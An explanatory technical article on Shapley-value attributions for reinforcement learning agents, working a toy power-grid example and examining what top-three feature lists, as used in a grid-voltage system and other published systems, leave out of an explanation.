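# Explaining reinforcement learning decisions by their top three features: why the list is cut and what the cut loses

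## How a reinforcement learning decision is reduced to a short list of features

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes how its environment responds and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Most modern agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and people cannot read the reason for an action from the network's weights. One common remedy is to score every measurement the agent received by how much it influenced the decision, then show a person only the few with the largest scores, often three. The result is called a top-k list, where k is the number of entries.

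### A decision on a power grid

*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) trained an agent to hold voltages steady on a simulated distribution network with 33 buses, the points where lines and loads connect. At each step the agent observes a state of 37 numbers, called features: the 33 bus voltages, the on/off status of two capacitor banks (which raise the voltage near them) and the positions of two tap changers (which alter a transformer's turns ratio). The agent then picks one of nine actions, such as switching on the capacitor bank at Bus 24 or doing nothing. The reward drops as voltages move away from their nominal value, drops sharply for every bus more than 5 per cent away, and includes a small penalty for operating equipment.

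The policy is the learned rule that connects the two ends of this. It maps a state $s$ to a probability $\pi(s,a)$ for each action $a$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose several voltages have sagged and the agent switches on the bank at Bus 24. An operator, the person who supervises the agent, may want to know which of the 37 numbers led to that action. This question is about the action, not the return. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign points right and the car turns right, but the route to the left is exactly as long. The sign therefore strongly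 influences the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. Top-k lists like those Jadhav and colleagues produce explain actions.

The answer to the operator's question is a set of attributions, one for each feature. An attribution is a signed number that measures how much the feature moved the policy's output for this one decision, relative to a baseline. The output may be the action's probability or the logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability. The 37 attributions form the attribution vector.

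### Shapley values worked by hand

The usual rule for computing attributions comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here, the features are the players and the policy's output is the payoff.

A toy policy with three features is enough to show the calculation. Let $a=1$ if the voltage at Bus 17 is low and 0 if it is nominal. Let $b=1$ if the tap changer at Bus 6 has already moved up a step, which makes further help less urgent. Let $c=1$ if the capacitor bank at Bus 24 is off. The probability of switching the bank on is

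$$f = c\,(0.30 + 0.60a - 0.24b).$$

When the bank is already on, $c=0$ and the probability is zero. In the current state all three variables equal 1, so $f=0.66$. The baseline is a quiet grid with nominal voltage, the tap changer in neutral and the bank on, so $f=0$.

The method switches the features from their baseline values to their current values one at a time and records how much each step changes the output. The amounts depend on the order, and three features can be ordered in six ways.

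| Order of revealing | Voltage | Tap changer | Capacitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| voltage, tap changer, capacitor | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| voltage, capacitor, tap changer | 0 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| tap changer, voltage, capacitor | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| tap changer, capacitor, voltage | 0.60 | 0 | 0.06 |
| capacitor, voltage, tap changer | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
| capacitor, tap changer, voltage | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
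| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.48 |

The low voltage adds nothing while the bank still counts as on, and 0.60 once the bank's true status is in. Averaging over the orders splits that joint effect evenly between the two features. The Shapley value of a feature is this average marginal contribution. Written over subsets instead of orders, for $n$ features in a set $F$, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

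where $v(C)$ is the policy's output when only the features in $C$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before feature $i$. For the voltage, two subsets contribute: the capacitor alone, with weight 1/6, and the capacitor with the tap changer, with weight 1/3. That gives $0.60/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.30$, as in the table.

Every row of the table adds up to 0.66, and so does the row of averages. This is the efficiency property:

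$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(F) - v(\varnothing).$$

The attributions sum to the output minus the baseline. This property, called efficiency, is one of four axioms that Beechey and colleagues restate for action probabilities. Linearity means that the attributions for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of the two policies' attributions. Symmetry means that features that contribute equally to every subset get equal credit, and nullity means that a feature that never changes the output gets zero. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

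### What the agent would do without a feature

A policy network needs all its inputs, so computing $v(C)$ requires choosing what to put in place of the features treated as unknown. Most software takes these values from background data, a set of reference observations. According to its documentation, SHAP, the most widely used family of tools for estimating Shapley values, replaces a missing feature with the values it takes in the background set and averages the outputs. For large problems, the documentation recommends a single reference value or a clustered summary. Jadhav and colleagues collected 50 states from a controller acting at random and condensed them into 15 cluster centres. Their baseline is therefore the policy's average output over states typical of random switching, which may not resemble the states on a normal day on the network.

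The choice of reference grid can reorder the list. If the toy policy and the current state stay the same but the reference grid has its capacitor bank off, the bank's status no longer differs between the two, so its attribution falls from 0.48 to 0. The voltage's attribution rises to 0.60 and the tap changer's moves to −0.24, summing to 0.36, which is 0.66 minus the new baseline of 0.30. The bank's status has gone from first place to zero attribution, although the agent and its decision have not changed. Both rankings are valid, but one explains the difference from a grid with the bank on and the other the difference from a grid with it off, and a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell which.

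The explanation also depends on an assumption about how unknown features relate to known ones. Beechey and colleagues imagine two cars at the same junction, both certain to turn right when they see a sign giving direction and distance. Car A chooses at random if the direction is hidden. Car B turns right if it sees either item and chooses at random only when both are hidden. For the right turn, direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0 in car A, while each gets 0.25 in car B. The two cars behave identically whenever the sign is fully visible, so watching them on ordinary roads would not reveal which explanation is correct.

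For a trained policy, the two standard options are to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones or from states consistent with them. Independent draws can create impossible states. For example, voltages at neighbouring buses in a power grid move together, so combining a low voltage at one bus with a normal voltage at its neighbour from another day may describe a grid state that could not occur. Consistent draws avoid this but can credit a feature the policy never uses if it is correlated with one the policy does use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP, the estimator Jadhav and colleagues used, draws features independently by default. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant, Causal SHAP, that accounts for dependencies between state features.

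### KernelSHAP and LIME

Computing exact Shapley values requires a separate averaged policy output for every subset of features. Three features have only eight subsets, but the grid agent's 37 features have $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) identify this exponential growth in computation as the obstacle to practical use and train a second network to predict the attributions for any state. KernelSHAP is a more common method that needs no training and no access to the policy's internals.

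Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found that the Shapley values are also the answer to a regression problem. Treat each subset as a data point whose target is $v(C)$, and look for numbers $\phi_i$ whose sums over the subsets come as close as possible to the targets:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|C|<n} w(C)\Big(v(C)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(C)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

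The weight $w$ is infinite for the empty and the full subset, so the fit must pass exactly through both, which is the efficiency property again. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the two conditions as explicit constraints, while *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, mentions replacing the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

The regression gives the right attributions but fits the policy's outputs poorly. For the toy policy, all six intermediate subsets have equal weight, and the solution is again 0.30, −0.12 and 0.48. The additive approximation built from these values differs from the policy's output on all six subsets, by between 0.12 and 0.30. For example, with only the low voltage revealed, the policy's output is 0 and the approximation is 0.30. The two match only when no features or all features are revealed. An attribution vector divides a total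 fairly among the features, but it can be a poor guide to what the policy would do if one feature were different.

A regression can run on a sample, so KernelSHAP evaluates the policy on a limited number of subsets and solves for all the attributions at once. In *shapr*, the sampling follows the weights $w$, so very small and very large subsets are drawn most often. With 37 features, a draw is between nine and ten times as likely to contain exactly one feature as exactly 18. By default, SHAP evaluates the model $2n + 2048$ times per explanation, or 2,122 times for the grid agent. According to its documentation, more samples lower the variance of the estimates.

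According to the same documentation, since version 0.47.0 KernelSHAP by default selects ten features with a lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and estimates attributions only for those ten. A grid agent's 37 attributions then include at most ten non-zero values, even before anyone sorts them. The attributions still sum to the full difference from the baseline, so the contributions of the other 27 features are spread over the ten selected.

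LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the older method and also fits a linear model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate altered copies of the input by switching some of its components off, run the model on each copy, and weight each result by how close the copy is to the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is a width the user sets. They then minimise the weighted squared error, allowing at most K nonzero coefficients. Since an exact search over all sets of K features is intractable, the algorithm picks K features with a lasso and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

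Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP are both additive feature attribution methods and differ in their sample weights, loss function and complexity penalty. LIME sets these three heuristically, so its coefficients need not add up to the model's output minus the baseline.

### The top-k step

The last step is to keep the k attributions with the largest absolute values and discard the rest. Jadhav and colleagues set k to 3, so they discard 34 of the 37 attributions.

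Sorting by absolute value matters because a strong push against the chosen action is as informative as a strong push towards it. For the toy policy with its original baseline and k = 2, the list includes the capacitor (0.48) and the voltage (0.30) but omits the tap changer (−0.12). The remainder, which is the sum of everything left out, is negative here because the listed features add up to 0.78, more than the 0.66 they are supposed to account for. The efficiency property applies only to the full vector, so the first few entries need not add up to the total. Jadhav and colleagues write that the attributions decompose the decision "with no unexplained residual", which applies to the 37 numbers they compute but is not guaranteed for the three they pass on.

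LIME also limits its list to K features, but it refits after choosing them, so their coefficients adjust to the absence of the others. Cutting a finished Shapley vector involves no refitting, so each remaining number keeps the value it had when all the features shared the total. Two lists of three features can therefore look alike while their numbers mean different things.

### Why keep only the largest

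Human memory, the way people explain things to one another, the limit built into LIME and the size of a screen are reasons for a short list that concern readers and displays. The expectation that small attributions are negligible or noisy is a claim about the agent or the estimate, so it needs different evidence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation makes sense to people (plausibility) and helps them reach a goal (utility) from whether it matches the process that produced the output (faithfulness), and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. The limits of human memory can therefore justify designing a short list, but they cannot show that the 34 missing features had little effect on the decision.

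The argument from memory usually starts with the psychologist George Miller, who in 1956 estimated that a person can hold about seven items at once. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he wondered whether the recurrence of seven in different tasks was more than coincidence. *SUBPLEX* (2020), which presents explanations for groups of cases, cites Miller's limit in requiring that most attributions be close to zero. Later estimates are lower. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* gives roughly four for theories in which memory has a fixed number of slots, and *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not silently rehearse. A designer can therefore find support in the literature for a list of either three or seven entries. A rival theory sets no limit on the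 number of items and holds that people store each one less precisely as the number grows.

Even a settled number would be hard to apply, because recall experiments take the items away before the test, whereas a list on a control-room screen stays in view. It is also unclear what counts as one item. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) uses the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember when split into CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, an experienced engineer might read five low voltages at the end of one feeder as one item, while a newcomer might read a single entry with a bus number, a voltage and a signed score as three items.

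Another argument for a short list comes from how people ordinarily explain events. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes as the explanation. One study he cites mapped the causal chain behind a fatal car accident described in a few paragraphs and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention only a handful.

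The research Tim Miller reviews supports short explanations, but it gives much less support to choosing features by the size of their attribution. In these studies, people pick causes that are abnormal, intentional or recent, and above all causes that separate what happened from an alternative they had in mind. His example is the Challenger space shuttle. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen, but only the seals explain it, because oxygen is present at every launch. A ranking by absolute attribution has no test for abnormality beyond what the background data happen to provide. It also does not normally compare the chosen action with the one the operator expected. Its baseline is the policy's average output for the chosen action, but the operator may want to know why the agent switched on the bank at Bus 24 and not the one at Bus 12. In 2017, Miller knew of no study that had used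 human selection biases to choose among a model's causes. His review also passes on a set of conflicting design principles, which are that an explanation should be sound, be complete and not overwhelm the user.

Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of features in LIME's explanations for similar reasons. They argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it by inspecting the weights. The limit is therefore a concession to the reader, and it can exclude features that contribute significantly. They suggest that the limit, K, could be as large as the user can handle and could vary between cases, but they use a constant and leave the alternatives to later work.

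*LEMON* (2021) explains programs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It sets K, the number of features in an explanation, to 5 as a reasonable number for people to take in, a choice based mostly on what is practical for the user. On one dataset, faithfulness was worse at very low values of K but changed little once K reached 3. This is the right sort of evidence for claiming that a few features are enough, but it comes from matching product records, with coefficients refitted for each K. The result may well be different for a grid controller with 33 coupled voltages.

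Limited screen space is one reason to cut the list, and probably the easiest to work around. A bar chart can show 37 causes, far more than the two or three that fit in a sentence. *Explainable AI* (2017) says that visualisation might be a powerful way to show many causes at once, but argues that longer causal chains still require selection. Space is tighter when the explanation is prose, as it is for Jadhav and colleagues, who give the three features to a language model that writes a short paragraph for the operator.

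Jadhav and colleagues state that attribution values near zero indicate "negligible influence". The same idea can also be assumed without being stated. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) suggests that a non-technical user may find it simpler to understand that a few highly informative features dominated a prediction. That is true only when a few features did dominate it, which depends on the policy and the state, regardless of the reader's technical training.

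"Small means negligible" also conflates two claims. One is that the agent barely uses the feature. Under the nullity axiom, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, but a zero doesn't prove that the feature is unused, because a feature that raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others can also average out to zero. The other claim is that the estimate is too rough for small values to mean anything. That depends on the number of sampled subsets and would be a reason to draw more of them. If sampling error is large enough to obscure the small attributions, it may also determine which feature ranks third and which ranks fourth.

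## How many features published systems show

Across eight published systems that compute Shapley values for reinforcement learning agents, the number of features a person sees depends more on whether the explanation is a chart or text than on how many features the agent takes as input. Most of the charts show every feature, while the written explanations name one to three. Jadhav and colleagues explicitly set the number at three, so their voltage controller is the easiest system in which to follow what happens to the features left out.

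### From 37 inputs to a prompt

The grid agent is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Jadhav and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In 50 test episodes, the agent cut the average number of buses below the permitted voltage from 10.7 to 0.9. Under the heaviest loads, the average fell from 22.6 to 3.2.

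After the agent picks an action, KernelSHAP estimates the 37 attributions from 80 samples. The program then writes the top three into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI.

The prompt has four parts. The first lists the voltage at every bus and flags any outside the limits. The second gives the chosen action in plain words, such as activating the capacitor bank at Bus 24. The third lists the three selected features, each with its bus number, voltage reading and attribution. The fourth gives background on the grid, including the voltage limits, what each device does and how the buses connect.

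GPT-4o-mini receives the whole voltage profile but only three of the 37 attributions. Its input shows that the voltage at Bus 30 is low, but not whether that reading influenced the policy. If the paragraph it writes mentions Bus 30, an operator cannot tell whether the low voltage influenced the agent or simply stood out in the readings.

The language model can miss more about device states than about bus voltages, because the opening part of the prompt, as Jadhav and colleagues describe it, covers only the voltages. The prompt includes a tap changer's position only if it ranks among the top three features. In the toy policy, a list of two left out the tap changer, which was the one feature that counted against the action. A language model given such a list could not mention that feature.

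The prompt contains neither the sum of all 37 attributions nor the remainder, so the paper's claim of "no unexplained residual" does not apply to what GPT-4o-mini receives. Suppose the three scores are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07, which add up to 0.28. That is nearly all of the total if the full sum is 0.30, but if the full sum is 0.90, the other 34 features contributed 0.62. The prompt shows the same three scores in both cases, so GPT-4o-mini has no basis for writing more cautiously when the remainder is large. One extra line giving the remainder would supply that basis.

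### Three formats for the same three features

Jadhav and colleagues compare three ways of presenting the result to an operator. The simplest is a ranked list of bus numbers and scores. With the invented scores above, it might read "Bus 17: 0.12; Bus 16: 0.09; Bus 24 capacitor: 0.07". The unit of these scores is unclear, because the paper's text describes them as contributions to the action's probability but its formula uses the logit. A score of 0.12 would mean 12 percentage points if it measures probability, but if it measures the logit, its effect on the probability would depend on the logits of the other eight actions.

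According to Jadhav and colleagues, the ranked list represents current practice for power systems and follows Ke Zhang and colleagues, who in 2022 explained an agent for emergency control of a transmission grid. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP that works backwards through the layers of a neural network and so needs access to its internals. Elsewhere in their paper, Jadhav and colleagues describe the output of Zhang's system as "raw numerical attribution vectors", which suggests a score for every feature. If so, the three-entry list shows fewer features than the explanations it is meant to represent, and the comparison of formats leaves out the full vector.

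The second format puts the same three features into fixed sentences. When the voltage at Bus 17 is 93 per cent of nominal and has the largest attribution, the template produces "The primary factor is Bus 17 voltage at 0.93 p.u." and adds that this is below the limit of 0.95. The template omits the attribution score but indicates the feature's rank with the word "primary".

The third format is the paragraph from GPT-4o-mini. The model is instructed to assess the situation, justify the action, describe the expected effect and name any buses to keep watching. The justification has to link the action to the listed features through "a physical causal chain". In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the low voltage at Bus 17 "results from excessive loading on the downstream lateral branch" and that activating the capacitor bank at Bus 24 "would provide localized reactive support".

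This explanation is closer to how an engineer would talk, but part of it is not about the agent. The agent observes voltages and device states, not loads, and the prompt as described does not list loads either. The language model therefore inferred "excessive loading" from the voltages and the background knowledge. The inference may well be correct about the grid, but loading was not an input to the policy. The language model is also told to supply a causal chain whichever three features it receives, so a poor selection could produce a paragraph as fluent as one based on a good selection.

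The generated paragraphs are longer than the template's text, averaging 61 words against 33, but a standard readability formula puts them at a lower school grade (10.4 against 12.9). Under the heaviest loads, more than 22 buses start below the limit, and the ranked list and the template can name at most three of them. The generated paragraph can name others because the prompt flags them all, but anything it adds about those buses is based only on their voltages.

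All three formats start from the same three features, so comparing them cannot show whether three is enough. The paper's evidence for using three is a separate comparison, in which a language model graded explanations that used one, three, five and ten features.

The paper describes some details of the system inconsistently. The language model is GPT-4o-mini in the method section, but GPT-4 is the default in the comparison of settings. The tap changers are at Buses 6 and 28 in the list of inputs, but one is at Bus 0 in the results. The preprint's abstract also mentions shunt regulators, which none of the nine actions operates. Jadhav and colleagues later published the work in *Energies*, with a revised abstract that lists only capacitor banks and on-load tap changers. The tap changer mismatch is the most awkward for an operator, who needs an explanation to give a device's correct location.

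### Charts that keep the low-ranked features

Three studies that plotted attributions without announcing a cut each drew a conclusion from features near the bottom of the ranking.

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, explain an agent that drives a simulated car along a single lane. The agent has seven inputs: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two speed limits and the distances to them. Its action is a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). Their chart shows all seven inputs, each as a curve along the route. The curve is red where the input raised the action, blue where it lowered it and grey where it had little effect.

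On the test drive, the influential inputs change from place to place. Over the first 70 metres, the car's low speed pushes the action up. At about 250 metres, the current speed limit jumps to 33.3 metres per second and becomes a strong reason to accelerate. Around 300 metres, the approach of a lower limit pulls the action down. A top-three list made at each moment would include much of this information, but the reader would have to compare dozens of lists to find the pattern.

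Liessner and colleagues also explain a single moment, 270 metres along the route, when the agent accelerates at close to the maximum of 1. The current speed limit contributed 1.45. This is more than the whole action, so the other six inputs together must have lowered it. A reader who saw only the top entry would learn why the car accelerated, but not that any other input reduced the acceleration.

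The two inputs that describe the speed limit after next are mostly grey, and Liessner and colleagues conclude that they seem less important to the agent. That conclusion calls for caution, because the car's sensors reach 150 metres and two changes of limit were never within that range at the same time on this route. The distance to the second change therefore stayed at its maximum throughout, and the agent had no occasion to use it. A reader can spot this because the chart shows each input's value as well as its influence.

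The next study also produced a surprising set of small attributions. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a robotic arm to move a lever to a chosen angle. The agent has 20 inputs, including joint angles and velocities and the lever's position, current angle and desired angle. It has four outputs, three for moving joints and one for the gripper, so each time step produces 80 attributions. Remman and Lekkas displayed these for a whole episode with the real arm in four force plots, one per output. The height of each coloured band shows the size of a contribution.

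The largest contributions came from the current and desired angles of the lever, followed by the distances between the gripper end of the arm and the lever's base. These results agreed with intuition, but the joint angles contributed very little, even though three of the four outputs move the joints. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the attributions may be inaccurate, because the method assumes independent inputs and the measurements on a robot arm are correlated. A top-three list would have shown only features that agreed with intuition, giving them no reason to doubt the attributions.

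The same study also provides the best argument against showing every feature. Remman and Lekkas found it hard to tell from the plots whether to trust the agent more or less. They suggest converting the inputs into more familiar quantities, such as positions in space instead of joint angles, which would make each entry easier to understand but might not reduce the number of entries.

In the third study, *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to admit or reject requests for network slices, which are virtual networks that run on shared physical equipment. An optimisation program checked whether each request would have fitted on the network. The agent admitted 42 per cent of requests, and rejected 29 per cent that would not have fitted and 29 per cent that would have.

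Asdikian and colleagues explained the unnecessary rejections with Shapley Value Explainable Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), an earlier method from Beechey and colleagues. SVERL fills in unknown features from states that are consistent with the known ones, weighted by how often the agent meets those states. The bar chart shows the average absolute attribution of all 14 features. The top two features measure how well connected the network's nodes are, and the third is the number of links that slices already use. The next four are free and occupied bandwidth and free and occupied processor capacity. The new slice's requested bandwidth ranks twelfth, and its requested processor capacity ranks last.

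Asdikian and colleagues conclude that the agent rejects feasible requests because the network looks congested, and that the agent gives little weight to what the request needs. Cutting the chart to three bars would have removed all four capacity measures, which provide most of the evidence for congestion. It would also have hidden the low rank of the request's own demands, which is probably the most useful finding for anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent. The ranking averages many rejections, so the top three for a single rejection could differ.

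A low rank may partly reflect the test, as with the car. Asdikian and colleagues point out that the requests in their simulation were fairly similar. Each needed 5 to 20 units of processor capacity per node and 5 to 10 units of bandwidth per link. An agent that seldom receives an unusually large request has little reason to learn to check for one.

These charts suit an engineer who is checking an agent before deployment and has time to study them. An operator who has to accept or override a switching action may not have that time, so a shorter display is reasonable, but someone should have looked at the longer one first.

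### Shortening the list by grouping

Merging related inputs can also shorten a display, in principle without discarding anything. Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues do this in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model* for a NASA tool that recommends which runways an airport should use for arrivals and departures. The tool is a reinforcement learning agent that learned only from historical records, using conservative Q-learning to guard against overestimating the value of actions the records do not cover.

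The agent has 32 inputs. Twenty-four are on/off indicators for the hour of the day, and the other eight describe traffic, wind, visibility, cloud ceiling and general weather conditions. Ebensperger and colleagues use KernelSHAP to compute an attribution for each input, then combine the attributions into groups. For example, the two wind components become one entry, and the hours are grouped into blocks of six.

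The procedure gives each group the average of its members' attributions. Since Shapley values add up, the sum would be more natural. Suppose the six indicators in a block of hours have attributions that total 0.60. Their average is 0.10, so the block ranks below a single input with an attribution of 0.20, even though the block moved the output three times as far. The averages also no longer add up to the output minus the baseline. Sums would solve both problems, but attributions with opposite signs would still cancel. If the eastward wind favoured a runway configuration as strongly as the northward wind counted against it, the entry for wind would be zero.

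Ebensperger and colleagues report that wind, cloud ceiling and visibility were the most important factors at the airports they studied, and that the hour of the day also contributed at Denver. Averaging may have understated the hour's importance at every airport.

### Written answers without a fixed number

In the two remaining systems, the number of features depends on what a language model chooses to write.

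*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers typed questions about an agent. The test agent controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. It has six inputs: the four water levels and, for each of the two lower tanks, the gap between the actual level and its target. One language model selects an explanation method and another describes the resulting plot. The system uses DeepSHAP for questions about influential inputs.

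One sample question is which variable contributed most to the agent's decisions at a particular moment. The answer gives one input for each pump. For pump 1 it is the gap in tank 2, with an attribution of +5.8, and for pump 2 it is the gap in tank 1, with −1.35. The user also gets the plot, so the short text does not have to contain the whole explanation.

Kim and colleagues do not set k. They instruct the language model to be brief because users "may be distracted by too much information", and they limit the published answers to 200 tokens (word fragments), though users can raise the limit for more detail. The number of features therefore depends on the question and the length limit, and it may vary between runs because the system enforces no fixed output format. In their tests, the best version matched about 97 per cent of 90 questions to the right kind of explanation. They did not test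 whether shorter answers distracted people less.

*Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (Meer, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent that decides when a drone should switch its mobile connection from one base station to another. The agent's inputs include the drone's position, the amount of data waiting to be sent, and the strength and quality of the signals from several stations. A language model receives the input values, their DeepSHAP attributions and the agent's score for each action. The sample explanation gives two reasons for a switch: the new station's signal was 40 per cent stronger, and the data buffer was empty, so switching would cause little disruption.

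Meer and colleagues describe no cut before the attributions reach the language model. This avoids the problem in the grid system, where the language model has no attributions for 34 features, but it leaves the language model to select features without a stated ranking rule. In their charts, buffer size and the drone's position have the most influence on average over many decisions, and position has the largest effect in the one decision charted individually. Yet the sample explanation does not mention position. It may describe a different decision in which position hardly mattered, but a reader who has only the explanation cannot check this.

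Meer and colleagues propose fixed templates, confidence scores and operator review to guard against invented or misleading text. Templates can keep the wording accurate, but a reader would not learn from them that an influential feature was missing unless the template also required features to appear in order of attribution.

### The stated reasons for each number

| Agent's task | Source | Inputs | Features shown | Reason for the number |
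|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage | Jadhav and colleagues | 37 | 3 | Scores from a language-model judge |
| Grid emergencies | Zhang and colleagues | Unknown | Apparently all | Unknown |
| Car speed | Liessner and colleagues | 7 | 7 | None given |
| Robotic lever | Remman and Lekkas | 20 | No cut stated | None given |
| Network slices | Asdikian and colleagues | 14 | 14 | None given |
| Runway choice | Ebensperger and colleagues | 32 | Groups of inputs | Easier to interpret |
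| Water tanks | Kim and colleagues | 6 | 1 per pump in the sample text | Too much information may distract |
| Drone connection | Meer and colleagues | No total given | 2 in the sample text | None given |

The number of inputs explains little of this variation. The water-tank answer includes one of six inputs for each pump, while the chart for network slices shows all 14. ADESSE, which explains advice to human decision-makers, shows six features, and work on the AI Clinician, which recommends treatments for sepsis, shows five.

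Kim and colleagues' concern about distraction is plausible, but it supports showing few features, not any particular number. Of the groups in the table, only Jadhav and colleagues report testing different values of k, and their judge was a language model, not an operator. Their system uses three features for every decision, whether the other 34 attributions add up to almost nothing or to more than those three.

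## What the omitted attributions contain: the mathematics

Whether three features are enough to explain a decision depends on what the other 34 attributions add up to, and a few sums over the attribution vector measure that. Let $L$ be the set of listed features, and let the net shift be the policy's output minus the baseline, $v(F)-v(\varnothing)$. By the efficiency property, the remainder equals the net shift minus the listed attributions:

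$$R=\sum_{i\notin L}\phi_i = v(F)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in L}\phi_i .$$

It also helps to know what share of the whole the list accounts for, either ignoring signs (coverage) or respecting them (net share):

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in L}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in F}|\phi_i|},\qquad \text{net share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in L}\phi_i}{v(F)-v(\varnothing)} .$$

Coverage always lies between 0 and 100 per cent, but the net share can fall outside that range. For the toy policy, a list of only the capacitor and the voltage accounts for 87 per cent of the absolute attribution and 118 per cent of the net shift, because the omitted tap changer lowered the output.

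### A list that misses most of the decision

In an invented example, the grid agent's probability of switching on the bank at Bus 24 is 0.85 and the baseline is 0.25, so the net shift is 0.60.

| Features | Number | Attribution of each | Joint attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at Bus 17 | 1 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Status of the bank at Bus 24 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Tap changer at Bus 6 | 1 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
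| Voltages at neighbouring buses | 24 | +0.02 | +0.48 |
| All other features | 10 | −0.002 | −0.02 |
| Total | 37 | | +0.60 |

A top-three list contains only the first three rows, which account for 0.30 of the 0.80 in absolute attribution (37.5 per cent) and 0.14 of the net shift (23 per cent). The neighbouring voltages together contributed 0.48, four times as much as the top entry, but none of them is on the list. An operator would conclude from the list that the voltage at Bus 17 was the main reason for switching, when a better summary is that voltages had sagged across most of the feeder. This matters if the operator suspects a faulty sensor at Bus 17 and is thinking of overriding the agent.

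Adding the line "all other features: +0.46" would correct the impression. This takes almost no computation, since it needs only the output, the baseline and the three listed numbers. The line can still mislead when omitted attributions cancel. If ten omitted features had +0.05 each and ten had −0.05 each, it would show zero, although those features carried 1.00 in absolute attribution. Printing separate totals for the omitted attributions for and against the action avoids this. In the invented decision, those totals are +0.48 and −0.02.

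Signs also matter within the list. The absolute values of the three listed attributions add up to 0.30, but their signed sum is 0.14. Without signs, the tap changer looks like a reason for switching the bank on, when its position counted against doing so. The fixed-sentence template that Jadhav and colleagues tested prints no scores, so a reader could easily mistake an opposing feature for a supporting one.

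Attributions can cancel in a different way when they are averaged over many decisions. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's signed attribution to an action's probability, averaged over the states the agent visits, is exactly zero when the same visits supply the baseline. This happens because attributions measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, which sum to zero. Averaging absolute values, as in the chart for network slices, avoids the problem but hides the direction of each feature's effect.

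Another remedy is to let k vary, adding entries until the list reaches a set coverage. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the toy policy needs two entries and the invented decision needs 20. The longer list shows the operator that no small set of readings dominated, but it is nearly unreadable, and its last 17 entries are an arbitrary selection from 24 tied voltages. A designer could cap the list at a few entries and print a warning whenever coverage falls below the threshold.

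### Credit spread over correlated readings

The 24 small attributions could come from a policy that relies on all 24 voltages or from one that relies on a single voltage. Suppose the 24 voltages always move together and the policy reads only one of them, which moves the output by 0.48. The marginal approach draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, so the voltage that the policy reads gets 0.48 and the other 23 get nothing. The conditional approach draws values consistent with the known features, so knowing any one voltage determines the rest. Whichever voltage comes first in the order gets the full 0.48, and averaging over orders gives each 0.02. For the same policy and state, the voltage that the policy reads therefore heads the marginal top-three list but is missing from the conditional one.

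Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, describe a similar choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". They explained tree-based models that use 13 features, some of them strongly correlated, to predict whether a student will answer correctly. Rankings computed in the two ways agreed almost perfectly, which is reassuring for overall rankings, but the sizes of individual attributions still differed. These rankings also averaged over up to 5,000 predictions per run, whereas a list for a single switching action involves no such averaging.

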